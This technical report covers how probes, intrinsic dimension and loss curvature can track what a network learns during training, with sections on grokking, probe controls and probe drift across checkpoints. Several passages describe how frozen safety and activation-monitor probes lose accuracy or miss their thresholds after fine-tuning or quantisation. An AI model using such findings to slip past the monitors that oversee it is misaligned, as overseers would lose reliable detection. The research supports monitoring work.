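# Monitoring what a model learns during training with probes, intrinsic dimension and loss curvature

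## What the training loss leaves out

Training a neural network makes many small corrections to its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. The people running the training mainly watch the loss, a single number for how badly the network predicts. A falling loss shows that the network is improving, but not what it has learned. Researchers have tried to find that out by taking measurements inside the network. This report covers three kinds: probes, the intrinsic dimension of the network's internal vectors, and the curvature of the loss. In *TRACE*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) present a toolkit that records all three during one run, and they observe that the usual dashboards plot only scalars such as the loss and the gradient norm.

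### The parts of a training run

Each layer of a network takes in vectors and computes new ones. The vector a layer computes for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word), is called a hidden state or representation. At each training step, the algorithm runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the gradient (the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of that move. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one training step.

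For a language model the loss on a text of $n$ tokens is the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each token that in fact came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats.

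Training loss is the loss on the data used to update the model, while validation loss, or test loss, is the loss on data held back from training. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a large general corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Pretraining usually uses each text about once, so the training loss on a new batch is close to a validation loss. But in small experiments that repeat the same data for thousands of epochs, the two losses can diverge widely.

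### What an average hides

An invented example shows how little of a change may reach the average. Suppose that closing brackets in program code make up 2% of the tokens in a validation set, and that between two checkpoints the model learns to match them. Its loss on those tokens falls by 0.3 nats, which means that it now gives the right bracket about 35% more probability than before. Meanwhile its loss on dates, 5% of the tokens, drifts up by 0.04 nats, and its loss on personal names, 10% of the tokens, drifts down by 0.02. Nothing else changes. The total then moves by

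$$0.02 \times (-0.3) + 0.05 \times 0.04 + 0.10 \times (-0.02) = -0.006 \text{ nats.}$$

The loss falls from 2.500 to 2.494, a difference easily lost in the fluctuation from batch to batch. If the loss on dates had risen by 0.16 nats, the total would not have changed.

Real runs look much like this on a large scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and followed the loss of individual validation tokens from checkpoint to checkpoint. A typical token's loss stayed on a high plateau, dropped within a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. They fitted each curve with a sigmoid,

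$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(t - \tau_i))],$$

in which $\tau_i$ is the step at the centre of the drop for token $i$, $\Delta_i$ the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ its abruptness and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ the later plateau. The drops had much the same shape whenever they occurred. What varied was the timing: many tokens early, fewer and fewer later on. Adding up equal-shaped drops with that spread of timings reproduced the slope of the smooth total. A sigmoid has room for only one main event per token, so the fits cannot show how many tokens improve in several stages. The timing itself looks solid, since the same token dropped at about the same point in runs with different random seeds.

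*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a similar case in a variant of the language model BERT. The model's ability to use contexts of different lengths developed in a sequence of jumps while its validation loss declined gradually.

Averaging the loss over fewer tokens only partly solves the problem of averaging. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small transformer, the standard language model architecture, to add three-digit numbers, then grouped the output tokens by the shape of their loss curves. The groups matched the digit's position in the answer fairly well but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. Even in the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When predicting a token depends on several skills, its loss curve mixes them, so grouping whole tokens cannot separate them. The researchers then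 split each token's loss change by how the parameters had moved along directions of high curvature. In the best group this produced, 97% of the tokens involved a carry.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network generalises to unseen data long after it has fitted its training set. This is the standard example of a large change that the training loss does not show. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic operations. In their best-known run, they trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy showed hardly any sign of generalisation until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

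The validation loss in that run rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Anyone who stops training when validation loss rises would have stopped long before the network generalised.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found out what happens during such a wait. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs of numbers. They worked out the trained network's algorithm by hand. It represents numbers as rotations at five frequencies and adds them by combining the rotations. They then went back to earlier checkpoints, removed those frequencies from the output and recomputed the loss on the training data, which they call excluded loss. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 the training and test losses stayed flat while the excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to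 depend on the general algorithm for answers it had previously memorised. The test loss fell sharply only afterwards, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The measurement is convincing but hard to reuse, because it required fully working out how one network solves one task. Nanda and colleagues add that it provides no threshold for predicting when the transition will happen.

A plateau can be misleading even without memorisation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parities, a task in which the label is the product of the values at a few unknown positions in a long string of plus and minus ones. Every batch was new, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise, but the error still stayed near chance for most of the run and then fell quickly. The theoretical analysis shows that the gradient steadily strengthens the weights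 on the relevant positions during the plateau. The networks were not searching at random, since a random search would sometimes get lucky and finish far ahead of the median, and none of the many trials did.

It is less certain how far this carries over to ordinary training. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but in a slightly non-standard set-up and in a weaker form than on arithmetic. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped training texts by the step from which the loss on them stayed low, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions. In the mathematics groups they plot, accuracy jumped after the loss on the matched texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model had fitted later. I would not put much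 weight on the jumps themselves, because each question group contains only questions that the model started answering correctly at a given checkpoint and kept answering correctly, so the selection itself partly produces the jumps. With only ten checkpoints, the timing of the jumps is also approximate.

Generalisation can disappear as unobtrusively as it arrives. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, kept training two standard grokking networks far beyond the usual end, in one case to about ten million steps, and test accuracy collapsed again while training accuracy remained perfect. (Martin is also the author of the diagnostic tool that the paper recommends for detecting the collapse.)

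### Three signals

Excluded loss can be computed only after someone has worked out how the network performs its task. Probes, intrinsic dimension and curvature are attractive because they require much less prior understanding of the network, and each measures something different.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict one chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's hidden states. The model stays fixed while the probe is trained. Training requires labelled examples, so probes can detect only properties that someone thought to label.

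Measuring intrinsic dimension requires no labels. A hidden state may consist of several thousand numbers, but the hidden states for a body of text may lie close to a curved surface where a few dozen coordinates are enough to specify a position. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed. It describes the shape of the whole set of hidden states, so a change in it does not show which property of the text is involved.

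The current loss is the value of the loss function at the network's current parameters. Curvature describes how the function behaves around that point, including whether a small step in some direction raises the loss sharply or barely changes it. Two checkpoints with the same loss can have very different curvature.

### Three tests

All three quantities change during training, but so does almost anything measured on a network. Whether the change is informative depends on three questions.

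To add information beyond the loss, a signal must change when the loss does not. Excluded loss clearly does. But parameters keep moving on a plateau even when nothing useful results, so the signal must also be checked against runs that did not later improve.

A signal gives early warning only if it changes before the behaviour of interest. One that moves together with test accuracy may help to explain a transition, but it gives no warning. A claim of early warning should state both a lead time and a false-alarm rate. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report both in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They recorded the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 training examples and scored each run by how badly a simple linear model predicted the short-term movement of that distribution. The score ranked runs well, with an AUROC (the chance that a randomly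 chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen run without grokking) of about 0.93. It was much less useful as an alarm. At the chosen threshold, the alarm went off in four of the five grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also in six of the twelve others. The 95% interval for the lead ran from 142 to 2,426 steps, and the same threshold produced almost no alarms on another set of seeds.

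Over a whole training run the loss falls and accuracy rises, so any quantity with a steady trend will correlate with accuracy. Comparing only models or checkpoints with nearly the same loss removes that trend and tests whether a signal adds information beyond the loss. Models with equal loss can still differ in accuracy on downstream tasks, so there are differences for the signal to predict. The result depends on whether training or validation loss is matched. Training loss is practically the same before and after grokking, and a signal that distinguishes the two states may still add nothing to the validation loss, which anyone with held-out data can compute.

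### The cheap rivals

The total loss is an easy baseline to beat, so a new signal should also do better than the other numbers that a training run produces with almost no extra computation.

The most direct of these is validation loss by category, which averages the same loss separately over code, dates, arithmetic or whatever groups matter. In the bracket example, it would show the whole drop of 0.3 nats if someone had made brackets a category. Finer-grained losses can also guide training. When Wang, Yang and colleagues gave more weight to samples whose tokens were due to be learned in the coming interval, validation loss fell 11% faster. But these losses do not reveal every skill. For carrying, the loss curves of the relevant tokens did not stand out.

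The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, and it measures how steep the loss is at the current parameters. Training code commonly computes it at every step already. Single readings are noisy. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a different indicator of grokking, describes a smoothed variant that averages the gradient over roughly the last 100 steps.

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, is a serious candidate for predicting grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) summarises a line of research that ties the timing of grokking to this norm, in which networks start with a high norm and generalise once they have drifted to a lower one. The sources disagree about how much warning it gives. According to *ILDR*, the norm typically shifts at or after the transition. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the sum of squared weights was already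 falling during the 8,000 epochs in which both losses were flat, but it dropped sharply only at the transition. An alarm set for a sharp drop would therefore have come late, while tracking the gradual decline would have given much earlier warning without showing exactly when the transition would happen.

That downward drift depends on weight decay, a term in the update that continually shrinks the parameters. When Prakash and Martin switched it off, their image network grokked while its norm was rising. Even where the norm falls, it only partly tracks generalisation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports pairs of checkpoints with nearly identical norms and very different test accuracies. It also compares seven predictors of the time remaining until grokking, using 1,436 measurements made before grokking occurred. Its own measure, based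 on how evenly a spectrum of eigenvalues is spread, explained 51% of the variance. None of the others, including the weight norm and a stand-in for training loss, explained more than 38%.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori found that the weight norm remained a strong indicator of which kind of training was under way when comparing runs, but did worse within runs. When they disturbed the parameters slightly, the network reacted most during periods that scored high on their own measure, while sorting the same periods by weight norm gave the opposite order.

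## How a probe is trained on a checkpoint and what its accuracy means

Training a probe takes little effort. Most of the difficulty lies in working out what its accuracy means.

### The procedure

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed OLMo-2 1B, a language model with one billion parameters and sixteen layers whose developers published checkpoints from early in training. The property was whether a sentence contains a morally loaded word. The labelled examples were 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The model processed each sentence, and at each layer Reblitz-Richardson averaged the hidden states of all its tokens into one vector $h$. (Other studies take the hidden state of a single token, often the last.) A linear classifier, here a logistic regression, converts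 that vector into a probability that the sentence belongs to the loaded class:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Training the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average negative log-probability of the correct labels,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p(1 \mid h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1 - p(1 \mid h_i)\big)\big].$$

Many researchers add a penalty on the size of $w$ so that the probe fits less noise. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states. The probe classifies a state by how far it lies along that direction, and $b$ sets the threshold. A property with many values, such as part of speech, needs one direction per value.

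The last step is to score the probe on sentences it was not trained on. Reblitz-Richardson did this for 16 layers at each of 37 checkpoints, for a total of 592 probes. The texts, labels and train-test split must stay the same at every checkpoint, because changing them can change the accuracy even if the model stays the same.

### Refitted and frozen probes

A refitted probe gets a new $w$ and $b$ at every checkpoint, so its accuracy shows whether any linear rule can recover the property at that checkpoint. A frozen probe keeps the $w$ and $b$ from one checkpoint, so its accuracy also falls when the same information is still present but has moved to another direction.

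A two-dimensional example shows the difference between a refitted probe and a frozen one. States with the property cluster around $(1, 0)$ and an equal number without it cluster around $(-1, 0)$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate. The best probe has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$. By a later checkpoint, training has rotated every state by an angle $\theta$, so the clusters centre on $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $(-\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$. A refitted probe rotates with them. The frozen probe still uses only the first coordinate, so its accuracy becomes $\Phi(\cos\theta / 0.5)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

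| Rotation | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 180° | 2.3% | 97.7% |

At 180° the frozen probe gets almost everything wrong, although the states contain the same information as before. The rotation need not change the network's output. If the next layer multiplied each state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and training rotates $h$ to $Rh$ while replacing $W$ with $WR^\top$, then $(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh$ and the loss does not change.

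A shift can lower a probe's accuracy without changing how well it ranks the states. If both clusters move one unit to the right, half of the states without the property cross the frozen threshold, and accuracy drops to 75%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes this pattern in safety probes. Refitting them after a model update changed their AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, by a median of no more than 0.01, but the frozen threshold missed its intended false-positive rate. Re-estimating only the mean of the hidden states gave about three quarters of the improvement from re-estimating both their mean and their scale.

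Real drift is more complicated than either example. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) between the old and new hidden states restored it in all nine cases. A rotation alone corrected about half of the drift.

A frozen probe loses accuracy faster under some changes to the model than others. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes for properties such as harmful requests and personal data, then updated the two underlying models in twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, did so in 43% of cases. Retraining the probes recovered most of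 the loss, so the property could usually still be read from the model's activations. Some probes last much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that probes trained on an early checkpoint to predict benchmark performance still reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint.

Comparing a frozen probe with refitted probes helps to diagnose a change in a model's representation but does not measure each part of the change exactly. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a language model through reinforcement learning on code, using probes to decode which items the prompt had paired together. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and that of the refitted probes fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The pairings therefore became somewhat harder to decode even after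 refitting, and the original direction became less accurate than a refitted one. They warn against treating the gap between the two final accuracies as the amount of rotation and the rest of the drop as lost information.

Refitting can also change a probe's score by itself, because several directions may separate the training examples equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted truth probes on trials involving an ally and tested them on trials involving a rival, under differently worded instructions to one model. For one wording, the frozen and refitted probes both classified the ally trials perfectly, but on the rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. A jump in a refitted probe's score may therefore come from refitting having produced a different direction. Both scores are worth recording, along with how much the refitted direction differs from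 the frozen one.

### Accuracy without learning

A probe can score highly because of what the network learned or because the labels are easy to guess from the input. Training the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much accuracy is possible without anything the network learned. The checkpoint at step 0 of a training run can serve as this baseline, so no separate network is needed.

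A probe's baseline accuracy on an untrained model varies widely between tasks. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained a language model on formulas of propositional logic, then trained a probe to tell whether two unseen formulas had the same truth value. The probe scored 98.8% on the trained model and 49.9% on a randomly initialised one, so nearly all of the accuracy above chance came from training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed for parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.3% on an untrained version that kept ELMo's word vectors. Most words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can usually give the right answer.

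Hewitt and Liang measured this shortcut with control labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always count as a verb. No language model can have learned these labels, so the probe must memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

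A linear probe on ELMo's first layer has a selectivity of $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$ points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real labels but 92.8% on the control labels, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy are therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

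Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers, as these results for the linear probe show:

| Hidden states | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe is barely more accurate on layer 2 than on the untrained network. But word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so the probe must be getting more of its accuracy from other information. Two checkpoints can likewise give similar probe accuracy even when the probes rely on different information.

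But random word labels are a somewhat artificial control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, where pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the hidden states encode word identity, so success on the control labels is not entirely due to the probe. A rise in selectivity may therefore mean only that the network has started to discard word identity.

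A control is more useful when it targets the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

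### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how easily a probe learns the labels from the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the states have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a probe learns to predict the labels from few examples, so the message is short.

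In the version that is easier to implement, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first $t_1$ labels use a code that treats all $K$ classes as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, and so on to the end:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

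Here $x$ stands for the hidden states, $t_i$ for the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ for the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ for the parameters of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. This takes ten probes, but together they train on only about as many examples as one probe on the full set.

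On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, a probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on control labels, so selectivity was negative. Description length was nevertheless shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits against 302), because memorising a random label for every word takes many examples. Description length also varied less with the probe's random seed. Changing the seed reversed the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy (97.48% against 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% against 97.48% with another), while their description lengths stayed clearly different. Description length is also useful for monitoring because it can keep falling after accuracy has reached its ceiling, as a probe may come to need fewer examples for the same final score.

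### Held-out words and constructions

Splitting examples at random can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. If the examples are sentence pairs, both sentences in a pair must go into the same set. A stricter test holds out every example that contains certain words, or every example of a certain construction.

Reblitz-Richardson built a second dataset for such a test, with 200 pairs in which a fairly mild word changes the moral character of an action, as when someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The pairs fall into four constructions that share almost no contrasting words. On OLMo-2 1B's final checkpoint, a probe trained on three constructions scored 84.8% on the fourth, close to the 85.8% it reached when trained on all four. A classifier based only on which words occurred scored 59.8% on the fourth. The 25-point gap between the probe and this classifier is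 good evidence that the probe detects something more general than particular words, though it does not prove that the property is morality rather than, say, kindness or harm.

### Noise between checkpoints

A probe's accuracy is an estimate from a limited test set. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.013$$

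for 90% accuracy on 500 items, or 1.3 percentage points. For the difference between two checkpoints tested on separate items, it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 1.9 points. A two-point move is thus only about one standard error and may well be chance. It would take some 1,700 items per checkpoint for such a move to reach the usual 5% significance level.

Testing on the same items at both checkpoints often makes a change in accuracy easier to detect, because only the items whose result changed contribute to the standard error. A two-point rise on 500 items is a net gain of 10 items. If 30 items went from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the standard error is $\sqrt{50}/500$, or 1.4 points, and the rise is unconvincing. If 12 improved and 2 got worse, the standard error is $\sqrt{14}/500$, or 0.7 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

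This calculation leaves out variation from the probe's own training. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the second dataset's measurements with four different splits into training and test pairs, average accuracy first reached 70% at step 4,000 for two splits and at step 7,000 for the other two. Searching through many readings can also turn up differences that are due to chance. A series of 37 checkpoints has 36 neighbouring pairs, so comparing each pair at 16 layers makes 576 comparisons, and about 29 of them would pass a 5% test even if nothing had changed. Similarly, picking the best layer by its test accuracy inflates the result, and Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their older analyses for that reason.

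### Decodable and used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is available to the probe. The network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the output changes.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by removing the property. For a probe direction $w$ of length one, the altered state

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

has no component left along $w$. Other directions may still carry the property, so a common method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a new probe on the altered states and repeats the removal until linear probes fail. If the network's predictions then get worse, it probably relied on the property. The paper found that high probe accuracy was no guarantee of this.

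Removing a property from a network's hidden states can lower performance just by damaging those states. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore compared each removal with random projections. In two of three cases, the random projections did more harm than iterative nullspace projection, so there is little reason to attribute the drop in performance to the missing property. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, passed this test in all three cases. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the class averages, and LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the property while changing the states as little as possible.

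Another option is to push a state towards a different value of the property. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. For items the model had got wrong, they shifted the state along a direction pointing towards the correct answer. This corrected 241 of 271 errors, while a random direction of equal length corrected only 21. The experiment shows that the network can respond to that direction, but not that the network normally uses it.

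Researchers can also swap hidden states between two checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this between base models and versions with further training, on a task about the authorship of a text. Probes at the positions of the text itself changed little with the further training. In OLMo 2, swapping the hidden states at those positions had no effect at any layer, but swapping them at later positions, from the middle of the network onward, transferred the change in behaviour. The further training had mainly changed how the model used information it already represented. Such swaps need care, because the resulting mixture of two models can behave in ways that fall outside the range of both.

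A probe on a model's hidden state can be right where the model is wrong even when the model's output scores still contain the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the correct class be 0 or 1, and let the model always give class 0 a score of 0, while class 1 gets $-2$ when the answer is 0 and $-1$ when it is 1. The model always picks class 0, yet class 1's score identifies the answer perfectly. A fair test of whether the model loses information before its output compares a probe on the hidden state with one on the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no advantage for the hidden state on late errors in Pythia-1.4B.

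A probe's failure to decode information doesn't prove that the model lacks it, either. Wu and colleagues' simple probe scored 50.1%, which is chance level, on their second model, trained to fill in masked tokens. Yet when they asked the model directly for the value of a formula, it was right 95.4% of the time.

### Random directions that never adapt

Frozen probes go out of date, and refitted probes can adapt in ways that have little to do with the model. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, avoid fitting a direction. They draw 256 random directions $a_j$ before training, keep them fixed, and record $q_j(x) = a_j^\top h(x)$ at each checkpoint. Any change in how these numbers relate to a property must come from the hidden states. An advantage over a single frozen probe is that rotating all the states should leave the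 average over many directions nearly the same, because random directions are equally likely to point any way.

The property in the experiments was difficulty, meaning the error the finished model would make on each input. The experiments used networks trained on three image tasks, with five seeds each, and compared the random directions with a linear regression refitted at every checkpoint. The table gives the average squared correlation with difficulty before and after training.

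| Task | Random directions | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating surface orientation | 0.018 → 0.026 | 0.093 → 0.187 |
| Classifying images | 0.0019 → 0.0023 | 0.011 → 0.189 |
| Filling in missing image regions | 0.0007 → 0.0048 | 0.062 → 0.201 |

For classification, the refitted probe improved greatly, while the values for random directions barely changed. Those values are small partly because the states have many dimensions. If the states in the two 192-dimensional networks, used for classifying and filling in, varied equally in all directions, a random direction would capture on average only 1/192 of the squared correlation that the best linear probe reaches, or about 0.001 at the end of training. A random direction picks up more of a property that lies along directions in which the states vary strongly. The classification result therefore suggests that difficulty became readable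 mostly along directions with a small share of the total variation, where a fitted probe can still find it easily.

A stricter version removes the part of each state $h$ that affects the output of the finished model's last layer. If $W$ is that layer's weight matrix, this part is $P_W h$, where $P_W = W^\top(WW^\top)^{+}W$ and $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse. The strict version uses only the remainder $(I - P_W)h$, scaled to length one. For filling in missing regions, the squared correlation in this remainder rose from 0.0007 to 0.0086, a larger rise than without the restriction. Decodable information about difficulty had thus built up in a part of the states that does not affect the output.

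Difficulty cannot be monitored while the model trains, because its labels depend on the finished model's errors. The random directions would work with any property whose labels exist from the start, but Chandrasekhar and Melnyk tested them only on difficulty, and only with images.

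## What probes have shown during pretraining and fine-tuning

Around 2020, several research groups began training their own small language models so they could save and probe many checkpoints. Later studies mostly use checkpoints that developers of larger open models publish.

### The first probe curves

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, for a million steps. During training they fitted linear probes for parts of speech, phrase types, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic roles (who did what to whom). All four scores rose at about the same time. The two syntactic scores rose steeply over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. The score for semantic roles peaked near step 150,000 and had fallen slightly by the end.

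The slip on semantic roles shows that more training does not always make a property easier to read, but these probes used only the eighth layer. Layers developed differently in the part-of-speech results, where those near the output started out worse than those near the input, overtook them and then declined. Semantic roles may therefore have become harder to read at the eighth layer without becoming harder to read in the network as a whole.

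Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, avoided this problem by letting each probe learn how to weight all the layers. They trained RoBERTa, another variant of BERT, for a million updates, tested about 62 checkpoints and counted how many updates the model needed to reach 97% of its best score on each test. It reached that level on the linguistic probes within the first 20% of training, but needed more than half of training on most tests of factual knowledge and common sense. Scores on many reasoning tests hardly improved.

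Only the linguistic tests in that comparison used trained probes. For facts, the model had to fill in a blank itself, which is harder than encoding information that a classifier can find. This difference in method probably doesn't fully explain the difference in timing. Another linguistic test used no probe and required the model to score a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. On most of the constructions tested, the model learned this about as fast as the probes suggested. In a pilot run, the training and validation losses began to flatten after 50,000 updates, or 5% of training. Much of the factual learning therefore came while the loss was changing little, but detecting it took a targeted test of the model's output rather than a measurement of hidden states.

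The order in which models learn syntax and semantics is less settled. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa on a much smaller corpus for hundreds of epochs. Probes for syntax neared their best scores after 30 to 60 epochs, while those for semantic roles and named entities kept improving. In ALBERT, probe scores for syntax and semantics had risen together. The two studies used different models, corpora and probe designs, so either result may depend on the set-up.

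Nikoulina and colleagues also compared probe scores with the loss. They deleted increasing shares of a network's weights, retrained the rest and probed the result. In most cases, probe scores fell as validation loss rose, so a probe would mostly have given the same information as the loss. The exception was CoVe, an older translation model, in which this relationship disappeared among the versions with low loss. A probe could provide information that the loss doesn't in that range, but the remaining differences in score may also have been noise.

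### When accuracy stops moving

Reblitz-Richardson's 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B cover the first 36,000 steps of training, about 76 billion tokens. Besides the two moral datasets, he probed sentence pairs that differ in a positive or negative adjective and pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical. The table gives accuracy averaged over all layers. The last column shows how well a classifier does using only word counts.

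| Contrast between the sentences | First step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 1,000 | 96.0% | 86% |
| A positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 97.6% | 80% |
| Mild words that change an action's moral character | 5,000 | 76.9% | 63% |
| Correct or broken grammar | 6,000 | 77.4% | 59% |

The order of the probes is weak evidence that the model learned morality before grammar because, as Reblitz-Richardson notes, it is also the order in which word counts make the task easy. The held-out constructions are better evidence of moral content. Accuracy on them rose from 55% at the start to 78% at step 5,000 and levelled off near 82% from about step 9,000.

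On the first dataset, accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps. To measure change after that point, Reblitz-Richardson proposes fragility. He takes the probe trained at a checkpoint, adds random noise to the hidden states of the test sentences and increases the noise until accuracy drops below 60%. The level at which this happens is the critical noise:

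$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma \in S : \text{accuracy on } h + \varepsilon < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $S$ is the set of noise levels tried: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A low critical noise means the representation is fragile.

If a state lies at distance $m$ on the correct side of the probe's decision boundary, the noise moves it towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probe still classifies it correctly with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$. If every state lay at the same distance, accuracy would fall to 60% at $m/\sigma = 0.253$, or $\sigma = 3.95\,m$, so critical noise would be about four times the distance from the boundary. That distance, and critical noise with it, can keep growing or shrinking after the probe classifies every test sentence correctly.

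The average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy barely changed. Such a fall could mean that the model's representation became more fragile, or only that its hidden states shrank, because halving all the states also halves their distances from the boundary and therefore the critical noise. To separate these explanations, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the states at every layer and checkpoint to the same typical size and retrained the probes. Critical noise was then nearly flat, at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. Rescaling also reduced the difference between layers. At the last checkpoint, late layers tolerated seven times as much noise as early ones before rescaling and about twice as much after it.

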